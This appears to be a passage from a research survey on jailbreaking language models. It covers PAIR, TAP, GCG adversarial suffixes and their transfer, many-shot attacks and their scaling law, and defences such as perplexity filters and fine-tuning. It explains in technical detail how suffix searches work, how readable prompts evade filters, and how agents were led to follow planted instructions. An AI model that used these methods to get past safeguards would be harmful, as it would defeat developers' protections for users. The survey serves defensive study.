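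The original papers reported attack success rates of 62% for PAIR on GPT-4 and 94% for TAP on GPT-4o. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the two attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* and got 64% and 86% under matching conditions. The rebuilt TAP never worked on GPT-5.1, a newer model. A faulty copy is an unlikely explanation, since the same version worked on GPT-4o. Developers have also adopted the technique, and OpenAI now uses attacking models to generate training data.

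How much PAIR adds to the plain request is less clear than its ASR suggests. Two studies tested it on the same two open models:

| Study | Model | Plain request | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 52% | 76% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 34% |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 31% | 48% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0% | 8% |

Chu and colleagues used easier questions than Nguyen and colleagues and allowed up to 50 revisions, while Nguyen and colleagues allowed at most nine responses and used a different judge. The attack success rate for Vicuna is more than twice as high in one study as in the other, but much of that difference also appears when the requests are plain.

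Best-of-N, from 2024, changes the request at random, for example by scrambling letters or switching capitals, instead of having a second model choose what to try next. A program sends many versions, each generated independently, and counts a success if any reply is harmful. The method works mostly by making many attempts, since prompts that had succeeded usually failed when the researchers sent them again at temperature 1.

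Repeating a request can raise its success rate even without rewording. One method in *JailbreakRadar* sends the plain question 50 times under different sampling settings (the rules for drawing each token) and counts as successful if any reply does. This method could only be used on the five small open models, where it averaged 68%, compared with 40% for the plain question asked once, 53% for PAIR and 57% for TAP. The comparison favours the repeated question, because it had 50 chances to succeed, whereas PAIR and TAP had one final reply each.

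The measured success rate also depends on the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests to Llama 2, a check for refusal phrases counted every request as a success, twice as many as their stricter judge did. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

### Replies that avoid refusal but are no use

A reply that isn't a refusal may still be worthless to the attacker. Souly and colleagues began with a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. When they tried to reproduce it, the replies were mostly vague or incoherent. Their own scoring method, StrongREJECT, has a language model mark whether a reply refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is. The two ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is:

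(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If the bookshop's chatbot says only that the culprit was close to the victim, it might get 0.25 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing, which average to a score of 0.5. A reply that names the culprit and explains the clues would get 1, and a refusal would get 0.

Five human raters scored 1,361 replies for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT was off by only 0.01. HarmBench, a classifier released at about the same time, was almost as close to the human scores.

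Most of the 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B scored poorly by this method. One possible explanation is that disguising a request makes the task harder for the model. To test this without refusals affecting the results, they ran two experiments. They first sent the disguised requests to Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety training, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Then they applied the same disguises to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

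This tendency across methods had important exceptions. PAIR and model-written persuasion were the most effective attacks, probably because their prompts use ordinary language that the target can follow. Attackers can also choose among methods. When Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 results for each request, the average score rose to at least 0.95 on all three models, although choosing the highest scores also includes some of the judge's mistakes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less ability when they have to decode a request.

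### Many attacks under the same conditions

Fang and colleagues had AI coding agents turn published papers into working attacks, which took 28 minutes each on average. They then ran 30 of these attacks on ten models, with the same requests and the same judge. The average difference between the rebuilt attacks' results and the original results was 0.26 percentage points, but individual attacks differed by as much as 20 points.

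GPT-5.1 had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 29.5%, but results varied widely between attacks. Six never worked, and one worked 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looked much safer, with an average of 9.1% and half the attacks failing completely, but an attack that has the model decode a hidden request step by step succeeded 82% of the time. Five of the 30 attacks are multi-turn, but the two that reached 94% and 82% are not among them.

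The disguises that worked also differed between models. Attacks that present the request as code, a database query or a technical specification had an average success rate of 65% on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants are more vulnerable because their developers train them to handle structured requests reliably. That is plausible, but the averages cover only three attacks.

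Small groups are also a problem for another of their conclusions, that drawing several candidate prompts and keeping the best works better than learning from the target's replies, as PAIR and TAP do. On GPT-5.1, the first kind of attack averaged 50.9% and the second 26.8%. But the first group has only five attacks, and two are versions of the same method, with success rates of 94% and 90%. The other three average about 24%, slightly below the attacks that use feedback. Each attack also kept the budget from its original paper, so the comparison didn't hold effort equal.

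*JailbreakRadar* found a similar spread on older models, with attack success rates on GPT-4 ranging from 8% to 80%. Its results for PAIR and TAP were steadier, at 40% or higher on all nine models, but TAP failed completely on the newer GPT-5.1. The two studies also report different success rates for PAIR on GPT-4, 80% in one and 64% in the other.

*JailbreakRadar* also tests the attacks against eight defences, which changed the ranking. Without defences, the most successful attack, which improves a hand-written template by random search, worked 87% of the time on average. Prompt-Guard alone reduced this to zero. It reduced PAIR's success rate only from 64% to 56% and TAP's from 65% to 59%, because both write a new prompt for each request and leave no fixed wording to recognise. With all eight defences running together, PAIR still worked 16% of the time and TAP 19%.

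## Optimised suffixes: experiments with access to the model's weights

PAIR and TAP use only the target's replies. The search for an adversarial suffix normally uses the model's weights as well, so the attacker can calculate how likely a particular reply is without waiting for the model to generate it. Even when a suffix fails, the attacker can learn whether it made the desired reply more or less likely.

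The standard algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Most later suffix attacks are variations on it.

### How the search works

The attacker first chooses a target, which is an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The algorithm then looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with that target. If the target consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is:

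*L*(suffix) = −log *p*(target | request, suffix) = −Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | request, suffix, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to open with the target, and about 4.6 if the probability is 1%.

The target is only the opening of a response because a request has many possible answers, and a complete answer would fit just one request. The opening repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. The method depends on the model continuing as it began, which is the weakness described in the theory of shallow safety training.

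The search is difficult because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but can't make a word slightly different. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token, too many to test at every step. GCG therefore repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token were put there.
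2. For each position, make a shortlist of the tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, each changing one token, and run the model on each to get its true loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest true loss and start again.

A toy example shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot for its opening hours, and the goal is to make the reply begin with "Gladly". The suffix is one word from a vocabulary of four. The model represents each word by a number *e*, and the probability of "Gladly" is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −2 + 2*e* − *e*². The current word is "lamp", which has *e* = 0.

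| Word | Value of *e* | Loss estimated from the gradient | True loss | Probability of "Gladly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 12% |
| river | −0.5 | 3.01 | 3.29 | 4% |
| teapot | 1 | 0.37 | 1.31 | 27% |
| green | 3 | −3.16 | 5.01 | 0.7% |

The gradient at "lamp" is −1.76, so the estimated loss falls by 1.76 for every unit that *e* rises. By this estimate "green" is by far the best choice, but its estimated loss is negative, which would require a probability above 100%. The gradient is accurate only very close to the current word, and "green" is too far away. Running the model on the candidates shows that "green" would raise the loss and "teapot" would lower it. The gradient was still useful for ruling out "river".

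In some settings, the gradient may add little. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG to plant instructions in the emails and files that an AI agent reads. They also ran a version that proposed swaps at random instead of using the gradient, but still checked them against the true loss. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. This was a prompt injection test on a single model, but it suggests that checking swaps against the true loss can account for most of the attack's success.

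### One suffix for many requests and models

The same search can produce a universal suffix by minimising the sum of the losses for several requests instead of the loss for one. Suppose the current losses for two requests are 3 and 2. One swap would change them to 1 and 5, and another to 2.5 and 1.5. The algorithm keeps the second swap because its total is lower, even though the first swap is better for the first request. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked for all the earlier ones. To find a suffix that also works on several models, they added up the losses from those models, which is simplest when the models divide text into the same tokens.

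The suffixes were trained on 25 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. They succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna 7B and 84% with Llama 2 7B chat. AutoPrompt, an older algorithm that tries replacements at only one position in the suffix at each step, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2.

Later studies found lower success rates for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) measured 40% with a separate suffix for each request and GPT-4 as the judge. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) measured 19.5% for one suffix trained on many requests, using different requests and a trained classifier as the judge. The 2023 test counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, which may explain part of the difference.

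Surprisingly, suffixes found on small open models in 2023 also worked on commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues trained suffixes on versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on 388 requests.

| Target | Plain request | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
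| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%). The last column also reflects repeated attempts, since it counts a request as successful if any of four suffixes worked, and PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt. Even so, a single suffix written for another model raised GPT-3.5's rate from about 2% to 34%.

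Training a suffix for longer didn't always help it transfer. Its success on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the open models kept improving. The suffix was probably becoming too specialised to the models it was trained on.

### Unreadable text and perplexity filters

GCG suffixes are usually gibberish because the loss takes no account of whether they make sense. The filters that catch them measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of *n* tokens:

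log perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

A long, normal request can hide a short suffix from this check. Suppose 60 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, precede 10 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 44. A windowed filter avoids the problem by checking short stretches of text separately. In this example, the last ten tokens have a perplexity of 5,000 when checked on their own.

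Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on GCG suffixes. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in AdvBench, so any rejection was due to the suffix. Across five models, the simple filter missed at most 1% of the attacks and the windowed filter missed none. However, the simple filter also rejected about 6% of normal instructions, and the windowed filter about 9%. A chatbot that refused so many ordinary requests would be of little use, so Jain and colleagues suggest treating a high score as a reason for further checks.

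An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss, so that the search looks for a suffix that is both effective and readable. When Jain and colleagues tried this, GCG couldn't achieve both goals. Once the suffixes reliably passed the simple filter, the attack succeeded about as often as it did with no suffix, and only 20% of the suffixes passed the windowed filter. Shorter suffixes did somewhat better, but at most about a third passed.

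That result showed a weakness of GCG that other search methods later overcame. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Vicuna 7B with one minute of computation per request. A filter that rejected prompts with more than five times the average perplexity of plain harmful requests reduced GCG's success rate from 74% to zero. The rate for BEAST, which builds a suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, fell from 94% to 44%. The rate for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by combining and mutating earlier ones, fell only from 79% to 77%.

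A stricter threshold stopped AutoDAN almost completely, but it equalled the average perplexity of the plain requests, so it would also have rejected many prompts that contained no attack. Perplexity filters therefore work well against the original suffixes, but stopping readable ones requires a defence based on the text's meaning.

### The cost of the search

Jain and colleagues estimate that the original attack needed 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models. The number per model matches the estimate from Chao and colleagues. The total is five to six orders of magnitude more than a typical attack on an image classifier needs. In the prompt injection tests by Hofer and colleagues, GCG took about 1.5 hours on a data-centre graphics processor for a single task and 22 hours for a universal attack. TAP took 0.6 and 2.4 hours respectively, and succeeded about twice as often.

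The computation needed to find a suffix matters less if the attacker can reuse it. A universal suffix can be sent again without another search, and an old suffix can be a useful starting point for a new search. Liu and colleagues found that most of the difficulty lies in the first token of the target. Once the model has written "Sure", the rest of the opening follows easily. For example, if the three tokens of an opening have probabilities of 1%, 90% and 90%, the loss is 4.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 4.8, nearly all of it from the first token.

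They therefore split the search into two stages. The first looks for a suffix that produces only the agreeable first token, whatever the request, and the second starts from that suffix and optimises it for the complete target. With the same total number of steps, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 19.5% to 39.0%. A starting suffix from a different model also helped, even though the two models tokenised text differently.

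Other successors to GCG change different parts of the procedure. According to *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), I-GCG changes the target, the updates and the starting point; AmpleGCG trains a model on successful suffixes to generate new ones; and DSN adds a refusal penalty to the loss. The paper's own method runs many short searches and continues the promising ones, instead of running one long search.

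An attacker who has a model's weights may not need a suffix because, as Jain and colleagues point out, they can remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model. A suffix is therefore mainly useful against models whose weights are secret, where it has to be optimised on one model and still work on another (transfer). This may be one reason suffixes are absent from logs of criminal use.

### Sensitivity to position

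A suffix is fitted to a particular sequence of tokens, and small changes can stop it from working. The search chooses tokens, but the attacker sends text, which the target's software may divide into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues therefore discarded any candidate whose tokens changed when it was converted to text and back.

The string's position in the prompt also matters. Eddoubi and colleagues used GCG to optimise strings for either the beginning or the end of a request, and tested 100 requests on five open models. The better position depended on the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, strings at the beginning worked for 60% of requests and strings at the end for 45%, while on Mistral 7B strings at the beginning worked for 71% and strings at the end for 94%.

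They also moved finished strings to the other end of the request and counted an attack as successful if either position worked. For strings optimised for the beginning, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%, but on Qwen2.5 only from 60% to 61%. Part of any gain comes from having a second attempt, but testing a string in only one position can still underestimate the risk.

### Which models a suffix transfers to

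Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each model's suffixes on the other four models. The table gives the attack success rates with the suffix in its original position at the end of the request. The columns are the models under attack.

| Suffix found on | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
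| Mistral 7B | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna 7B | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

Whether a suffix transferred depended mostly on the target model. No suffix optimised on another model worked on Llama 2, while suffixes optimised on each of the other models worked on at least a third of requests to Mistral. Some successes on Vicuna may not be due to the suffix, since Vicuna also answers many harmful requests without one. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 transferred best, or within a point of the best, to all four other models. This suggests that a suffix strong enough to defeat a resistant model is more likely to work on others.

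A failed search for suffixes doesn't prove that a model is safe. Suffixes optimised on DeepSeek worked against it on only 11% of requests, but suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked against it on 20%. The search on DeepSeek had therefore missed some effective suffixes.

### Why suffixes work

The best evidence on why gibberish can prevent a refusal comes from measuring the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as the model reads a prompt. Researchers can average the activations for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones, which gives the refusal direction. Earlier experiments showed that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

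Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to study why some suffixes work on requests they weren't made for. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination they calculated the "suffix push":

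push = (activations for the request) · **v** − (activations for the request with the suffix) · **v**

Here **v** is the refusal direction, and the dot product measures how far the activations point along it. If the dot product is 8 for a request by itself and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5.

A stronger push went with a higher chance of success on all four models. When Ball and colleagues considered this factor alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model. A suffix was only slightly more likely to work on a request whose meaning resembled the original one. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity at most doubled the odds, and hardly changed them on Vicuna. When they analysed several factors together, the push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the most important factor was how strongly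 the request activated the refusal direction without a suffix.

These are correlations, and the push is closely related to what it is supposed to explain, because a model about to comply would be expected to show less of the internal signal for refusal. Ball and colleagues therefore also changed the search to reward a stronger push. On Llama 3.2 1B, the share of request and suffix combinations that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports a causal role, although the effect was small and 2.1% was the best result from six settings. The average ordinary suffix worked on only about one request in seventy on this model, so universal suffixes are rare.

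Other research measures attention, which determines how much each token influences later ones. Eddoubi and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that in successful attacks, the later layers attend strongly to the suffix while the model writes the start of its reply. When the string came before the request, however, most layers attended more to the request and the attack still succeeded, so strong attention to the string is not necessary for the attack to work.

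The measurements show what a successful suffix does inside the model, but they don't explain why a particular string of gibberish has a strong effect. Attackers still have to find effective suffixes by searching.

### Why suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Models that learn from similar text may represent it in similar ways and share the same weaknesses.

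Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. To compare two models, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. If the two lists for a prompt about baking bread share 50 entries, they contain 150 different prompts, and the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The similarity of two models is this overlap calculated over all the prompts.

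They then sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to every model and collected ten replies to each prompt. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The prompts were ready-made jailbreaks of 33 kinds, so this part of the study provides little evidence about suffixes in particular.

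In a second experiment, which did include suffixes, Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate the answers that models from other families gave to harmless instructions. This raised the similarity of one pair from 0.28 to 0.42. GCG suffixes found on the retrained models worked better on the imitated models than suffixes found on the same models before retraining. The imitated models had supplied no harmful answers, so the improvement can't have come from copying their responses to jailbreaks.

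Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training. The experiment supports shared representations as a cause of transfer, but it doesn't rule out a role for safety training. Similarity between two models is also the same in both directions while transfer often isn't, so the strength of the suffix and the resistance of the target must matter too. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5's did on Llama 3.2. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, Llama 2's suffixes worked on Mistral, but Mistral's never worked on Llama 2. Both studies used small or older open models, so their explanations may not apply fully to the largest commercial ones.

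### Results on newer models

Direct attacks on open-weight models now vary widely in success between models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG with a fairly small search budget on three models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate on AdvBench requests was 62.6% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 39.9% for Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. A check for refusal phrases gave much higher figures for the two small models, 93.3% and 68.7%. The check did not work for GPT-OSS-20B because the model rarely used those phrases in its reasoning.

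Tan and colleagues attribute the differences to size, because the search is harder on a larger model. But the three models also come from different developers with different safety training, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Size can't be the only cause, because in *AnchorRep* (2026) GCG worked on 77% of requests to a Mistral model but only 5% of requests to Llama 3 8B. *AnchorRep* attributes this gap to Meta's safety training. The type of request also matters, as the success rate on GPT-OSS-20B rose to 12.3% when the harmful requests were for computer code.

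Low attack success rates with standard GCG may make these models look more secure than they are. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since written search algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones.

For closed models, outside researchers can test only transfer, which has become much weaker since 2023. Lian and colleagues tried ready-made GCG suffixes on two OpenAI models. On GPT-4.1, the suffixes succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the plain requests and over 40% for PAIR and TAP. On GPT-5, all four failed every time.

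Hofer and colleagues found a similar pattern for prompt injection. They tested seven other models with strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B. Larger Qwen3 models followed the planted instructions between 22% and 36% of the time, while GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less than 2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed them 1.9% of the time with strings made for a single task and 7.7% with universal ones. The instructions were for actions such as sending an unauthorised email, so these rates don't measure how often the models would answer a forbidden question.

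Readable optimised prompts transfer better. Lian and colleagues' method worked on 46.7% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 18.7% of requests to GPT-5. It averaged 99.7% on 26 open models, but in those tests the search could try up to 2,500 candidates per request and stopped as soon as one reply was judged harmful, so judge errors could have inflated the figure.

The GPT-5 results also reflect the effects of Azure's content filter, because Lian and colleagues accessed the model through that Microsoft platform. They believe that GPT-5 often began a harmful answer before the filter blocked it. However, according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter, so it isn't clear how often the model itself would have complied.

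GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and both companies have since released newer models. Weak transfer does not rule out effective suffixes tailored to these two models. Running the search directly on a model requires its weights, which normally only the developer has if the model is closed.

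## Many-shot prompts: experiments that vary the number of examples

A many-shot attack needs only a long prompt full of examples, with no access to the model's weights and no search for a special string. It relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt. If a prompt reads "otter 5, badger 6, stoat 5, hedgehog", a capable model will probably continue with 8 without being told to count letters. In a many-shot prompt, the pattern is an assistant that answers whatever the user asks.

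Earlier versions of the attack typically used 8 to 16 examples. Anil and colleagues tested the attack with hundreds.

### Results on models from 2023

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0 and three kinds of test. Some prompts asked for harmful help, for example with weapons or disinformation. Others asked yes-or-no questions that reveal malign personality traits such as psychopathy. A third group asked harmless questions after examples in which the assistant insulted the user. The attack didn't work at all with 5 examples, but it worked consistently with 256. The success rate for requests for harmful help was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

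On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful behaviour. A one-word answer is easier to elicit than detailed instructions, so 128 isn't a general threshold. Some of the team repeated the work with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, many-shot prompts succeeded more often than any other attack in that benchmark.

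An attacker who wants dangerous information usually can't write examples that already contain it, so Anil and colleagues tried examples on other subjects. For a request about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers a reason based on the Bayesian view of examples as evidence about the writer. Examples on the same subject repeat much of the same evidence, while varied examples each add something new.

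The attack also worked when the researchers swapped the "user" and "assistant" labels in the dialogue, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes seemed to make it slightly more effective, possibly because safety training hadn't covered these formats.

Combining many-shot prompts with other attacks gave mixed results. Asking the model to begin with an agreeable phrase raised the rate of harmful replies at every prompt length, so the attacker needed fewer examples. Adding a GCG suffix to every example helped greatly when there were few examples but much less when there were many. Anil and colleagues suspect that the suffix worked well only in the position they had optimised it for.

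### The scaling law

A success rate of zero gives no indication of how close an attack came to working. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. As they added examples, this probability followed a simple law:

−E[log *P*(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = *C* *n*^(−*a*) + *K*

*P* is the probability of the answer after a prompt with *n* examples, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over many requests and selections of examples. The left side is a loss like the one in the suffix search, but for a complete harmful answer.

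*C* sets the starting level, and equals the loss with a single example if *K* is 0. The exponent *a* sets how quickly the model learns from further examples, since each doubling of *n* multiplies the first term by 2^(−*a*). *K* is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches as the prompt grows. When *K* is 0, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where *C* determines the line's height, or intercept, and *a* determines its slope.

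Suppose *K* = 0, *C* = 10 and *a* = 0.5. With 256 examples, the loss is 10/√256 = 0.625, or a probability of about 54%. Reaching a loss of *L* takes (*C*/*L*)^(1/*a*) examples. If safety training doubles *C*, the attacker needs 1,024 examples to get back to 0.625. If it halves *a* instead, the attacker needs 65,536.

| Examples | *C* = 10, *a* = 0.5 | *C* = 20, *a* = 0.5 | *C* = 10, *a* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
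| 16 | 2.5 (8%) | 5 (0.7%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| 256 | 0.625 (54%) | 1.25 (29%) | 2.5 (8%) |
| 1,024 | 0.31 (73%) | 0.625 (54%) | 1.77 (17%) |
| 65,536 | 0.04 (96%) | 0.08 (92%) | 0.625 (54%) |

With 16 examples, the two kinds of improvement look identical, so a test with short prompts can't distinguish them. The difference matters in practice because context windows are limited. If 256 examples take up 70,000 tokens, 1,024 take up about 280,000, which fits easily into a window of a million tokens, but the 65,536 examples would take up about 18 million.

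The law is easier to follow with the invented numbers than with the real ones. A real answer is many tokens long, so even a model that would comply with the request is unlikely to produce one exact wording, and many of the measured losses were in the hundreds. A falling loss therefore shows that the attack is getting stronger, but it doesn't give the attack success rate.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, which means they learned faster from the examples. In the worked example, raising the exponent *a* from 0.5 to 1 would cut the number of examples needed from 256 to 16. The same kind of law described how models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. This suggests that many-shot attacks rely on the same in-context learning as harmless tasks, so it could be difficult to remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability.

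### Why safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while they trained models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the intercept, so the model became less likely to give a harmful answer to a short prompt. Neither reduced the exponent, so further examples still weakened the model's resistance as quickly as before, and a longer prompt could offset the training.

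Training models directly against the attack also raised the intercept and hardly changed the exponent. The researchers taught models to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested them with up to 30. A high enough intercept could still protect a model with a short context window, but an attacker can undo some of that protection by combining the examples with another jailbreak, which lowers the intercept.

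*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) combined fine-tuning with input cleaning, in which the company running the model removes genuine role markers from the user's text. An attacker then has to invent substitutes, so half of the attack examples in the training data contained made-up markers. The training data also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles to preserve the model's normal abilities.

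The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and prompts with up to 48 examples. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified as inappropriate.

| Test | Original model | Input cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
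| Insulting the user | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, and on three of the four tests it removed the downward trend. On the first set of harmful questions some slope remained, and by extrapolation the attack would begin to work again at about 256 examples. The study attributes the success of the fine-tuning to the made-up markers in the training data, because without them the protection didn't extend beyond the training cases.

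The result shows that training can change the exponent, but the evidence covers only one small model and prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. Input cleaning may also have looked more effective than it would on a larger model. Part of its effect probably arose because the small model didn't recognise the made-up markers as a dialogue, whereas Claude 2.0 handled unfamiliar labels without difficulty. The side effects were mild. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned equally well from harmless examples, although the judges preferred the original's style in ordinary conversations.

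### When more examples stop helping

Later experiments found curves that the law doesn't predict. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, tested many-shot prompts on open models from 2024. They tried each request three times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench.

| Model | 0 examples | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
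| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 3.1% | 16.2% | 31.9% | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.3% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 32.9% |

On GLM-4, eight examples worked nearly as well as 128. On Llama 3.1, the success rate peaked at 64 examples, then fell from 45.0% to 41.9%. The law is compatible with a success rate that levels off if *K* is above zero, but not with one that falls. The fall is small enough to be chance, but the same pattern appeared on HarmBench and with a stronger version of the attack, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

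That stronger version, called PANDAS, changes the examples instead of adding more. In some examples the user thanks the assistant for its answer, and in others the assistant refuses, then complies after the user objects. The mix of subjects also depends on the target request. These changes raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 from 45.0% to 74.2% with 64 examples, but the rate fell to 57.7% with 128.

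Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. Small models may not make good use of very long prompts, even when their context windows can hold them. Meta also trained Llama 3.1 to resist long-context attacks, and if that training used prompts of a certain length, the model may resist prompts of that length best. Their attention measurements offer some support for a limit on what further examples can add. In a prompt with 32 examples, the share of each example's attention that went to earlier examples rose at first, then levelled off after about the 24th example.

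### Defences that add text to the prompt

A developer can also add text to each prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tried two such defences against a prompt with 205 examples. Adding examples of refusals at the beginning reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while adding warnings at both the beginning and the end reduced it to 2%. They didn't measure how the warnings affected ordinary conversations.

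Defences that work on short prompts may fail on long ones. Ma and colleagues tested several defences on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

| Defence | 8 examples | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 48% | 42% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 48% | 42% |
| Reminder to follow safety rules | 0% | 42% | 44% |
| Random changes to the prompt | 0% | 38% | 42% |
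| Refusal examples at the start | 10% | 52% | 48% |

With eight examples, the reminder and the random changes each stopped the only attack that had succeeded without them. With 128 examples, neither made a real difference. The perplexity filter had no effect at any length because the examples are normal, readable text. Refusal examples at the start made attacks slightly more successful. The attacker's examples came after them, so the prompt resembled the PANDAS pattern, in which an assistant refuses at first and then complies.

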